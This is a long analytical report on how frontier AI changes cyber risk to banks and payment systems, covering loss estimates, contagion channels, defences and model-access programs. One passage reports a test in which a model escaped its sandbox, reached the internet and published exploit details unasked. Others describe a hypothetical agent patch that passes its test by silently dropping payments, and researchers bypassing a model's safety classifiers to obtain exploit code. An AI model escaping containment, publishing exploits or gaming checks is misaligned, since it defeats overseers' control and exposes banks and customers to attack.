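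Banco de España made the clearest case against alarm. In its spring report, it found "no evidence of an immediate systemic threat" from models like Mythos and considered the balance between attack and defense uncertain. It also suspected that Anthropic's announcement was partly commercial and noted that nobody had fully verified the model's abilities. Independent tests have since resolved much of the doubt about those abilities, but they don't show that attackers could disable many banks for days. The IMF's *Cyber Risk*, a chapter of its 2024 stability report, also found that no cyber incident had been systemic by then.

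Banco de España accepted that faster attacks on shared technology could have systemic effects. It expected other developers to match Mythos, which left limited time to prepare. It considered the existing European rules sound in concept, but wanted authorities to update their assumptions about how fast, automated and large attacks can be.

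## How much damage have cyber incidents done, and how much could they do?

The IMF's May post warned that extreme cyber losses could strain funding, raise solvency concerns and disrupt wider markets. It attributed the warning to "IMF analysis" without naming a study, but the source is almost certainly the cyber chapter of the April 2024 stability report. *Rising Cyber Threats Pose Serious Concerns for Financial Stability* (2024), an IMF blog post that summarized the chapter, warned in very similar words that extreme losses could cause funding problems for companies "and even jeopardize their solvency".

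That 2024 sentence concerned individual companies and did not mention disruption to wider markets. The chapter estimates how much one firm could lose and makes a separate argument about how trouble at one firm could spread to others. The loss estimates support the first two parts of the May warning, while the third, disruption to wider markets, depends on the argument about spread.

### What firms have lost

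The chapter, by Barbosa, Chen and colleagues, uses a commercial database called Advisen. It covers more than 170,000 cyber events at about 90,000 companies, collected from news reports, regulators, official breach notices and other data sellers. The events include both attacks and accidents, such as an employee publishing customer records by mistake.

Among cyber incidents with a known cost, the median direct loss was about $0.4 million, and three-quarters of losses were below $2.8 million. Direct losses include repairs, fines, ransoms and income lost while systems were down. Attacks typically cost about $0.5 million, more than five times as much as accidents.

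Nearly a fifth of the incidents hit financial firms, and about half of those hit banks. Financial firms around the world reported almost $12 billion in direct losses between 2004 and early 2024, including $2.5 billion since 2020. These totals are probably too low, because many countries don't require firms to report incidents, and firms that worry about their reputations may choose not to.

Direct losses also leave out customers who go elsewhere and money a firm later spends on better security. To capture these costs, Barbosa and colleagues looked at how share prices moved after 836 incidents. Returns fell by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points on average, an effect too weak to be statistically convincing. The effect was clearer at small firms, where returns fell by 0.3 to almost 0.6 points.

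The researchers also report that the drop in a firm's market value exceeded its reported direct loss in about 90 percent of cases. This is weaker evidence than it seems because they calculated the drop only for firms whose shares fell, according to the IMF's technical annex. Share prices move every day for many reasons, and a chance fall of 0.5 percent takes $100 million off the value of a $20 billion company, far more than the typical direct loss.

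### The worst loss in ten years

A median is a poor measure of the worst case, because a few huge losses can outweigh thousands of small ones. Engineers have the same problem when deciding how high to build a flood wall. They can fit a curve, called a generalized extreme value distribution, to the river's highest level in each year and use it to estimate the level that the river should exceed in one year out of ten.

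Barbosa and colleagues did this with cyber losses. For each of 13 countries, they took the largest loss that any single firm reported each year. They divided it by the average firm's operating income in that country to make the countries comparable, and adjusted for differences such as economic size and the quality of internet infrastructure. Then they fitted the curve and converted the results back into dollars.

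| Largest cyber loss to one firm in a country in a year | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| All firms, median year | $58 million | $141 million |
| All firms, one year in ten | $536 million | $2.49 billion |
| Financial firms, median year | $21 million | $152 million |
| Financial firms, one year in ten | $285 million | $2.25 billion |

The last row means that in one year out of ten, the worst-hit financial firm in a country would lose at least $2.25 billion. The chance of any one bank losing that much is lower. Such a loss would nearly equal the total that financial firms worldwide reported losing from 2020 to early 2024.

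A firm's size determines whether a $2.5 billion loss would ruin it. That is about eight times the average company's yearly operating income, but JPMorganChase was spending $15 billion a year on technology, so it could absorb such a loss. Equifax, a US credit reporting company, paid more than $1 billion in penalties after a 2017 breach that affected about 150 million consumers. The rating agency Moody's later lowered its outlook for Equifax from stable to negative, but the company survived.

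The estimates are also quite uncertain. The researchers had 6,949 recorded losses, but the method uses only the largest in each country and year, which left 46 data points for their preferred version. The one-in-ten-year figure also "fluctuates substantially over time", according to the annex, so the eightfold rise for financial firms between 2017 and 2021 may owe a lot to the choice of those two years. (The chapter says the data end in 2021, while the annex says 2022.)

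The curve's most important number is its shape parameter, which describes how quickly extreme losses become rarer as they get larger. The researchers estimated it at 1.32. Any value above 1 means that the curve's average yearly maximum loss is infinite, because rare giant losses outweigh everything else. A curve with this shape that passes through the two 2021 figures for all firms implies a loss of about $57 billion once in 100 years. That figure is too uncertain to plan around, because 46 data points provide very little information about events that rare, but it shows how strongly estimates of the worst losses depend on the choice of curve.

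The data predate the AI models that alarmed the IMF in 2026, so the estimates don't include their effect. But the curve can illustrate what more frequent attacks would do. If the number of attacks doubled and each was as damaging as before, one year would bring as many attacks as two years did, and the chance of avoiding a $2.5 billion loss in a year would fall from 90 percent to 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9). Such a loss would occur about once in five years, and the once-in-ten-years loss would rise to about $6.3 billion.

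The figures also don't measure the total damage from an attack on many firms at once. If one flaw cost 20 banks in the same country $100 million each, the method would record a largest loss of $100 million and leave out the other $1.9 billion. It would also leave out any harm to firms that weren't attacked.

### How trouble at one firm reaches others

Barbosa and colleagues describe three ways a cyber incident can spread to the wider financial system. The first is lost confidence, when depositors or lenders doubt that a firm will survive and withdraw their money. The second is a lack of substitutes, when an attack stops a provider that customers can't quickly replace, such as a clearing house. The third is interconnection, through shared technology or financial links such as loans between banks.

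More than half of the technology providers that serve the world's systemically important banks have at least two of those banks as customers, which is some evidence that the conditions for these channels exist. The data come from public records of suppliers, which may be incomplete. The figure also doesn't measure how much a bank depends on a provider, because a company that supplies two banks with a minor office program counts the same as one that runs their payments.

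The chapter has more direct evidence on confidence. The researchers found no significant cyber run up to 2024, and attributed this to the limited effect of attacks on customers' transactions. They then looked for smaller withdrawals in the quarterly accounts of US banks from 2014 to 2022. They compared each bank's deposits after an attack with the level expected from its own recent record and the trend at other banks.

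At smaller banks, meaning the lower two-thirds by deposits, deposits were about 5 percent lower than expected roughly six quarters after an attack. This looks much more like customers gradually leaving than a run. For example, a bank that owes 92 to its depositors and lenders and has 10 in cash could pay out 5 percent of what it owes, or 4.6, without selling any loans.

To find out how large a withdrawal would be dangerous, Barbosa and colleagues turned to a rule called the liquidity coverage ratio. It requires a bank to hold at least as much in cash and easily sold assets as it would pay out, on balance, in 30 days of stress. The researchers calculated what share of its short-term deposits each of 88 large banks could lose before breaking the rule:

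share = (liquid assets − assumed outflow) ÷ (deposits × (1 − assumed withdrawal rate))

Suppose a bank has 130 in liquid assets and an assumed 30-day outflow of 100. It has 200 in short-term deposits, and the rule assumes that customers would withdraw 40 percent of them under stress. The share of these deposits that customers can withdraw before the bank reaches the limit is 30 ÷ (200 × 0.6), or 25 percent. If they withdraw that much, the bank pays out 50 and has 80 in liquid assets left. The assumed outflow also falls to 80, because it no longer includes 40 percent of the 50 withdrawn, so the bank is exactly at the limit.

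About one in five banks would fall below the limit if they lost 25 percent of their wholesale deposits, which come from companies and large investors, compared with about three in five if they lost the same share of their retail deposits. This is partly because the rule assumes households rarely withdraw their money, so banks have to hold less against retail deposits. That assumption would fail if a cyber incident frightened ordinary customers. Banks that could withstand only smaller withdrawals also tended to have worse cybersecurity ratings.

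Falling below the limit is a warning sign, but the bank still has money to pay people. The imaginary bank has 80 left. The researchers had little evidence on how much money would leave after a severe attack. Their closest example is Bulgaria's First Investment Bank, which lost 10 percent of its retail deposits in a run in June 2014, after false emails and rumors on social media suggested that it was short of cash. The run did not require any flaw in the bank's software. Since AI makes convincing false messages easier to produce, the Bulgarian run may be a better guide to a future cyber run than the slow withdrawals after past data breaches.

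### A bank that cannot send payments

Withdrawals take time, but missing payments can leave other banks short of money the same day. Thomas Eisenbach, Anna Kovner and Michael Junho Lee modeled this for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (2022). They used records from Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments between banks. In their scenario, an attack stops one of the five most active US banks from sending payments but not from receiving them.

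When an attacked bank can receive payments but not send them, money builds up there, and a healthy bank that keeps paying it can run short by evening.

Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee estimated that such an attack would affect 38 percent of the payment network on average. If banks responded to the uncertainty by holding back their own payments, the value of missing payments could rise to more than two and a half times the country's daily economic output. Banks would eventually make many of those payments, so the figure is not an estimate of lost output.

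This scenario doesn't show how likely such an attack is. Real banks might notice the problem and stop paying the attacked bank, and the Federal Reserve could lend to those that ran short. But the model includes harm to other banks, which is an important omission from the loss estimates. The attacked bank might spend only a few million dollars on repairs, an ordinary loss in the Advisen data, while many other banks struggled to pay one another.

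### What attacks and faults have done so far

The best-known cyber incident to affect a major market came on 8 November 2023, when ransomware hit the US arm of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC), China's largest bank. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. ICBC's US arm could no longer clear trades in US government bonds, which temporarily disrupted the Treasury market. Reuters reported at the time that the attack left the firm owing $9 billion to BNY Mellon, the bank that settled its trades. The debt was many times the firm's own capital, and its parent had to provide cash. The disruption stayed limited because the parent could pay and other firms could still clear trades.

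Late that year, a ransomware attack on Trellance, a cloud services provider, caused outages at 60 US credit unions. This was a correlated failure, but a small one, because the United States has several thousand credit unions and most of them, along with the large banks, kept working.

In December 2023, an attack on the Central Bank of Lesotho disrupted the national payment system and prevented the country's banks from making transactions. Barbosa and colleagues counted no cyber incident up to 2024 as systemic. That is reasonable for the global financial system, but less clearly so for Lesotho, where banks had no equivalent system to use instead.

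Attackers can also move prices without stopping any service. In January 2024, someone took over the social media account of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and falsely announced that the agency had approved a bitcoin fund. The price of bitcoin jumped and then fell.

Technical faults, not attacks, caused the two larger payment outages that Adrian and colleagues cite in their paper on cyberattacks. On 14 August 2023, a technical problem interrupted the Bank of England's settlement system and CHAPS, the service that British banks use for large payments such as house purchases. On 27 February 2025, a hardware failure stopped the euro area's TARGET payment services for much of the day and delayed some wages and benefits.

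Neither outage became a crisis, mainly because operators restored the systems within hours and the records of who owned what remained correct. Banks could queue their payments and send them later, and nobody had reason to think the money was gone.

These faults are good evidence that a modern financial system can survive most of a day without its central payment service, but weaker evidence of how it would cope with a deliberate attack. Engineers can usually trust their backups after a hardware failure, but after an attack they may have to check whether the intruder altered the records or left a way back in, and restarting too early could make things worse. An attacker can also choose the worst time, such as payday.

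The IMF's 2026 publications don't describe a larger case from that year. In June, Adrian and colleagues used the 2023 and 2025 faults as their recent examples, and in October, Vamvakidis and Wu named no incident. If an AI-enabled attack had disrupted a major financial system by then, they would have had good reason to mention it.

### What the October 2026 stress test measured

The IMF's global stress test estimates how much capital banks would have left after a severe economic shock. Capital is what a bank owns minus what it owes, so it determines how large a loss the bank can take. The banks that fell below regulatory capital limits in the October 2026 test held 22 percent of global banking assets, which could mean a few very large banks or many smaller ones. Banks below a limit may still be solvent, because regulators require capital well above zero.

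The test probably did not include a cyber shock. Vamvakidis and Wu call it simply an "adverse stress scenario" and discuss cyberattacks separately. The previous year's scenario, which the IMF (2025) published in an annex, was stagflation (weak growth with high inflation). It included paths for economic growth, unemployment, interest rates and the extra interest that companies pay to borrow, but no outage, theft or loss of data.

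A bank could pass the stress test and still be unable to make payments for three days after a cyberattack, so the 22 percent is not an estimate of how many banks an attack would bring down.

Capital would matter more if an attack came during a recession. Barbosa and colleagues cite later work by Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee suggesting that cyber risk may increase when financial conditions are bad. In a normal year, a bank with $5 billion more capital than regulators require could lose $2.25 billion, the amount the worst-hit financial firm might lose once in ten years, and remain above the limit. If a recession had already cost it $4 billion, the same attack would leave it $1.25 billion short. Vamvakidis and Wu also report that the banks that fell below the limits have growing links with investment funds and other nonbank financial firms, and strain could spread through these links.

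## What must be in place for defensive AI to protect the whole system?

An AI tool that finds flaws or detects intruders helps only if someone acts on its results. In May 2026, the IMF said that the benefits of defensive AI depend on integration, governance and human oversight, and that supervisors increasingly need to assess all three. Its post doesn't explain these terms.

### How a good tool can fail

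Integration means connecting the tool to the people and systems that must act on what it finds. Suppose a bank runs a model over its code and confirms 800 flaws. Its repair team can fix 40 a month, but 60 new ones turn up each month. A year later the bank has 1,040 open flaws and a list of them that would help an intruder. To clear the original backlog in that year, the team would have had to fix about 127 flaws a month, more than three times its actual rate. Sumeet Chabria of ThoughtLinks told American Banker that boards should prepare for budgets to double, with the extra money going to faster repair. He would spend it on engineers who can automate the work, and considers hiring more security analysts "exactly wrong". A bank in this position does need repair capacity more than another scanner, although consultants profit from advice like this.

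Governance means deciding in advance who owns the tool, which systems it may access and who must respond to its reports. Adrian and colleagues describe a test in which Mythos Preview escaped from its sealed environment, reached the public internet and emailed a researcher. It also published details of an exploit on public websites without being told to. If a model published details of an exploit for a bank's payment software during a security test, it would help attackers before a patch existed. Governance also means deciding who settles disputes between staff. If the head of security wants to take a flawed payment server offline and the head of payments refuses, the flaw stays open until someone has the authority to decide.

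Human oversight requires reviewers who have the time and knowledge to disagree with the tool. Suppose a program crashes on badly formed payment messages, and an AI agent fixes it by making the program skip those messages. The patch passes its test because the crash no longer occurs, but some customers' payments now disappear without an error message. A reviewer who knows payments would reject the patch if they had time to examine it, which they wouldn't with 200 others to approve that day.

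The IMF's "only if" is a little too strong. When a software maker uses AI to remove flaws before release, even badly run banks with no AI tools benefit. The condition does apply to AI tools that a bank runs itself.

### When an intruder gets in anyway

If a bank stops 99.9 percent of serious break-in attempts and faces 1,000 a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent. If AI lets attackers make 5,000 attempts a year, the chance rises above 99 percent, even though the bank's defenses are as good as before. Adrian and colleagues conclude that banks can no longer rely on prevention alone, because digital services keep adding places for attackers to try.

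The IMF wants banks to limit the blast radius, meaning how much damage one breach can cause. On a flat network, every machine can connect to every other. Segmentation divides the network into parts and blocks connections between them unless someone's work requires one. Access controls then limit who can use the remaining connections, and a "zero-trust" design checks every request, even one that comes from inside the bank.

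Imagine an intruder who takes over a loan officer's laptop at a bank with 2,000 machines.

| | Flat network | Segmented network |
|---|---|---|
| What the laptop can reach | All 2,000 machines | The mail server and the loan program |
| The administrator's password that the intruder finds | Works everywhere | Works only on that branch's 60 laptops |
| The payment server | Accepts the password | Accepts connections only from two administrators' machines, which need a physical key |
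| The backups | The intruder deletes them | The intruder can't reach them, and nobody can alter a copy for 30 days |
| The next morning | The bank has no payment system and no backups | The bank has 60 laptops to replace, and payments continue |

Segmentation also gives defenders time. Suppose an intruder needs 29 minutes for each move to another part of the network, which was the average breakout time in 2025. On the flat network the payment server is one move away, so a bank that takes 52 minutes to investigate an alert and isolate the laptop is too late. If the intruder has to cross three boundaries, the attack takes 87 minutes and the same bank can stop it. An attacker with AI might cross each boundary in ten minutes. The bank would then have 30 minutes, which is enough only if AI also speeds up the investigation.

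No bank can seal its segments completely. The loan program has to send approved loans to the payment system for payout, so an intruder who controls the program could submit a fake loan through a connection that the bank allows. Limiting the size of each payment, or requiring a second person's approval, would do more to stop this than another network barrier. Segmentation inside a bank also doesn't help when the cloud provider that the whole network depends on fails.

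Backups help only if the bank knows how to restore from them. Restoring 200 terabytes at one gigabyte per second takes about 56 hours, so a bank that plans to reopen within a day would miss its deadline, and it is best to discover this in a rehearsal. If the intruder got in 40 days ago, the newest backups may let the intruder back in. Staff would then have to restore an older copy and rebuild the later transactions from other records. Rehearsals also reveal simpler mistakes, such as keeping the emergency phone list on a server that an attack could lock.

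The IMF concedes that controls to stop an attack from spreading are "often costly and complex". Adrian and colleagues also call them difficult to implement, and neither publication estimates the cost. Much of it comes from old systems that exchange data through undocumented connections. Engineers have to find every connection before they block any, since blocking one they missed could interrupt something essential, such as payroll. Staff also lose time to extra logins. The bank pays for all this, but other banks also benefit when an attack doesn't spread to them.

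### What authorities had done by December 2026

Five of the Note's seven recommendations for national authorities directly concern the gap between attack and defense: surveillance of shared dependencies, oversight of AI and cloud providers, exercises, incident reporting and expertise.

Authorities first have to know which programs and providers many firms share. The EU has the most systematic approach. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which took effect in January 2025, requires financial firms to keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers, and supervisors can combine these to see where many firms depend on the same company. In the UK, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) run an AI consortium with industry that examines risks such as reliance on a few suppliers. In a 2025 report to Congress, the US Federal Reserve named third-party providers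 among its emerging concerns. These discussions and reports raise awareness, but supervisors can't use them to identify which banks would be disrupted if a particular provider failed. In July, Adrian still listed better visibility into AI dependencies among his three priorities for central banks.

Oversight of providers has advanced furthest in Europe, though slowly. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee began watching banks' reliance on cloud providers in 2018, according to HM Treasury (2024). In 2021 it concluded that, without more direct oversight, this reliance could increase risks to financial stability. Parliament created powers for that oversight in 2023, and the Treasury first used them in July 2026. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* names four "critical third parties", which are the British or European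 arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Regulators can now demand information from these companies, assess their resilience, and make and enforce rules for the services that finance depends on. Banks remain responsible for managing the risks from their suppliers.

The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) explains the regime's purpose much as the IMF would, saying that a failure at one of these companies could affect many firms or markets at once. But the list of critical third parties includes neither Anthropic nor OpenAI. Parliament's Treasury Committee had recommended designating AI providers as well as cloud companies, according to FIN.'s *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026). Because Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their clouds,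 the regime may cover AI indirectly, depending on which services regulators treat as critical. The government can also add companies later.

DORA created a separate EU regime for critical technology providers, and British and EU regulators now work together to oversee them, according to Mayer Brown's *EU/UK financial regulators collaborate on oversight of critical ICT third party providers*. The United States has relied more on existing banking regulation and guidance, Adrian and colleagues write.

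Exercises that cover both an outage and its financial consequences look harder to arrange, because operations staff and liquidity specialists usually rehearse separately. In 2024 the European Central Bank tested how 109 banks would respond if a cyberattack got past every defense and damaged the databases behind their main systems. It was right to assume that defenses would fail, but the test focused mainly on restoring operations. A combined exercise would also examine the financial effects and might reveal further problems. For example, a central bank lends against collateral, and a bank whose records are locked may be unable to show which loans it owns. Adrian and colleagues want central banks' contingency plans to cover the supply of cash during a cyber incident.

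Rules on incident reporting are more developed. DORA requires firms to report major incidents to their supervisors, and since 2022 US banks have had to notify their federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that they have had a serious one. In April 2025 the Financial Stability Board published a common format so that a bank active in many countries could report the same facts in the same way. Reporting can't stop an intruder who moves in 29 minutes, but it can help the next bank if the attacker needs days to reach it. US agencies are also pooling information about vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) refers to a clearinghouse, established by an executive order of 2 June, in which the company promised to take part.

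As recently as October, Vamvakidis and Wu were still calling for better incident reporting and resilience testing, so the IMF evidently considered both unfinished.

Adrian and colleagues' last recommendation is that supervisors have enough money, staff and technical skill, and check that banks do too. Governments have gained expertise in AI faster than in its effects on banks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested the safeguards on Anthropic's models, and Anthropic has promised early access and technical help to government evaluators. But someone who can test a model may not know whether a bank's payment system would survive an attack. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, connects the two fields by consulting with financial regulators about weaknesses that frontier AI introduces.

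British authorities were also early to tell banks what they expected. On 15 May, the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury told firms to take "active steps" in five areas, from governance to recovery. The statement drew together existing guidance and imposed no new rules. According to American Banker, no US financial regulator had published anything comparable at that time.

### Who gets the tools?

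JPMorganChase was the only bank among Project Glasswing's launch partners in April, although other large US banks were soon testing Mythos. Tearsheet's *What Fifth Third’s invitation to Project Glasswing says about the bank’s role* reports that Fifth Third, a regional bank, also got access. Most of the world's banks had no access to the model.

Nondisclosure agreements made this inequality worse. The big banks had passed on some lessons from the program, but the agreements kept them from sharing everything. In mid-May, Anthropic allowed its partners to share findings with regulators, other companies, open-source maintainers and the public. American Banker reported that US congressman Josh Gottheimer published a letter asking for this the same day, and urged OpenAI to do the same in its own program.

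Suppose JPMorganChase finds a flaw in a program that 500 community banks also use. It can now advise them to switch off the affected feature until the maker has a patch. A message to 500 banks is unlikely to stay secret, so it should describe the workaround and leave out the exploit. The message helps only the banks that have someone to read it and act on it.

For a small bank, running the model now costs less than dealing with the flaws it reports. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the newest version, released on 9 November, at $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) it reads and $40 per million it writes. Fable 5.2, the version for general use, costs the same. Suppose a search reads 500 million tokens and writes 50 million, for a total of $6,000. If it reports 200 possible flaws and each takes three hours to check, the checking requires 600 hours of skilled work. At $100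 an hour, that costs $60,000, ten times as much as the search, and does not include writing patches.

Many small banks write little of their own software, so their safety depends on their vendors. Ni (2026) reports in *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI* that community banks also rely on vendors to keep up with AI, and that their executives want regulatory standards to cover the added risk. Their request is reasonable, because a bank with five branches can't inspect a vendor's code and has little power to demand changes. Chabria advises banks outside Glasswing to make sure their vendors can legally and technically send early warnings as well as patches.

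Small banks' one advantage is speed. Ryan Hildebrand of Bankwell Bank told American Banker that his bank can't match JPMorganChase's security budget and competes on "speed of decision-making". Deciding quickly should help once a patch is ready, but not while the bank waits for a vendor to write one. Bijan Sanii, who heads the engineering firm Inetco, was gloomier, saying that hundreds of fairly significant institutions couldn't protect themselves.

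Banks in emerging market and developing economies (EMDEs) have similar problems with fewer resources. They use the same global software as banks in rich countries and can download a patch on the same day, but Adrian and colleagues warn that they may install it later because they have too few staff and weaker basic security. They also buy more custom-built programs from small vendors that take longer to write patches. If a small vendor takes 40 days to write a patch and the bank takes 50 to install it, the flaw stays open for 90 days, compared with 30 days if a global vendor takes 10 and a well-staffed bank takes 20.

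The Note suggests that countries with little computing power to spare use frontier AI first on the programs behind payment systems and other shared financial infrastructure, where one repair protects many banks. Until a patch arrives, banks can use compensating controls, which reduce the harm a flaw can do without removing it. For example, a bank might require a second approval for large transfers. The Note also calls for richer countries and international bodies to provide training and better threat intelligence.

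Access widened during the year. In June, Anthropic added organizations based in more than 15 countries to Glasswing, many of them vendors whose code others rely on. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a list of 14 of these countries that the Financial Times got from a source. India was the only emerging economy on the list. In August, Anthropic put Mythos 5 into its Claude Security product and launched a $35 million fund for securing open-source software, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

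The biggest change came on 6 October, when Anthropic announced a three-level program in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Before then, only certain vetted US organizations could use Mythos 5.1, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026). The basic level covers defensive work such as monitoring networks, responding to incidents and analyzing malware, and individual researchers can also apply for it. Testing defenses by attacking them requires a higher level, which is open only to organizations. On 30 November, Anthropic extended Mythos 5.2 to vetted US government security teams through an Amazon cloud service (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

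By December, a bank no longer needed a personal invitation, but it still needed a security team that could pass the checks and use the results. Many banks in poorer countries don't have such a team.

### More defenders, more chances of misuse

Each new organization with access is also another place from which criminals could steal it. If every organization had a one-in-200 chance of having its access stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 22 percent with 50 organizations, 63 percent with 200, and over 99 percent with 1,000.

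Anthropic can reduce the harm from stolen accounts by watching for suspicious use and closing them. It could not do this if someone stole the model itself. Its October program also requires members to let the company retain their data. By 15 December, members at the basic level must use logins that resist phishing and stop using API keys, which are passwords that let programs connect to a model and that work for anyone who copies them.

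Safeguards on generally available models are the other main protection. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both released in June, share an underlying model, but Fable has classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous. A defender and an attacker may ask for the same thing, such as a list of the flaws in a program. Anthropic therefore set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless.

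Amazon researchers still got Fable 5 to identify several flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same, so the bypass gave attackers little they didn't already have. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts more ordinary programming. Much of this disruption falls on small banks without special access, because the general models refuse most of their security work.

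The case for wider access depends on timing. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release them without safeguards. If that is right, restrictions give defenders about a year, which helps only if they use it to fix flaws. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, made the same argument during a panel at the IMF's annual meetings in October. Bangkokbiznews' *Anthropic ย้ำรัฐต้องมีกฎคุมเอไอ หวั่นภัยไซเบอร์กระทบความเชื่อมั่นระบบการเงิน* (2026) reports that he called for 12 months of intensive joint work while defenders still had some advantage, which they had because developers check who uses their strongest tools. He also said that voluntary measures by companies would not be enough and that governments needed enforceable rules.

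Sellitto sees defenders as ahead and the IMF sees attackers as ahead because they are measuring different things. Defenders have had better access to the best models, but attackers have exploited flaws faster than banks have repaired them. Better access therefore helps most where it leads to repairs. A vendor can repair its own software, while a bank that finds a flaw in that software can only report it and wait. This favors giving access first to vendors and to banks that maintain their own code, and then to other banks as they become able to use it. Anthropic sells access, so it would gain from a faster expansion than this.

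### When everyone's defense depends on the same few companies

One objection to defensive AI is that many banks could lose it on the same day if they rely on the same few companies. Anthropic says that the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500 already use Claude, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026). Much of that use is unrelated to security. Barclays, for example, uses it to process 120,000 client emails a day.

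Banks can lose access to defensive AI without an attack, and the clearest example so far began on 12 June, when the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that day. US banks therefore lost access too. Some US organizations got Mythos 5 back after government approval on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners, including those abroad.

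The order did limited harm because Anthropic's older models kept working and the two new ones had been available for only three days, too short a time for any bank to come to depend on them. A similar order in December, covering models that banks had used for months, would be more disruptive.

A bank that loses access to one provider's model can switch to another, but the same government decision can affect two American providers, and both may run on the same cloud. At the time of the June episode, the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. A model that the bank has downloaded and runs on its own machines is a better backup, because no outside company can switch it off. It may be weaker, but Anthropic's tests of the Amazon technique showed that weaker models can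 find some of the same flaws.

The effect of an outage also depends on which job the bank has given to AI. If a tool that searches for flaws stops for two weeks, repairs fall behind without customers noticing, but losing a tool that triages alerts causes trouble the same day. The imaginary bank with 10,000 false alerts a day needs only a small team while AI closes nearly all of them, and more than 200 analysts when it doesn't. A bank that has let those analysts go can't bring them back the same day. It would need a simpler fallback, such as rules that pick out the few hundred most dangerous alerts, and would have to practice using it.

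Regulators could require such plans. British regulators can already check how critical providers would recover from an outage, and the Treasury could designate an AI company as one if it met the legal test. But no British regulator can overrule a US export order, so banks outside the United States need a backup that doesn't depend on US permission.

Banks that did without defensive AI would avoid shared dependence on AI providers, but they would have to investigate alerts by hand while attackers used AI against them. That dependence is a stronger reason to keep a second model, some manual capacity and a segmented network than to give up defensive AI. A segmented network still limits an intruder's movements when every AI provider is offline.
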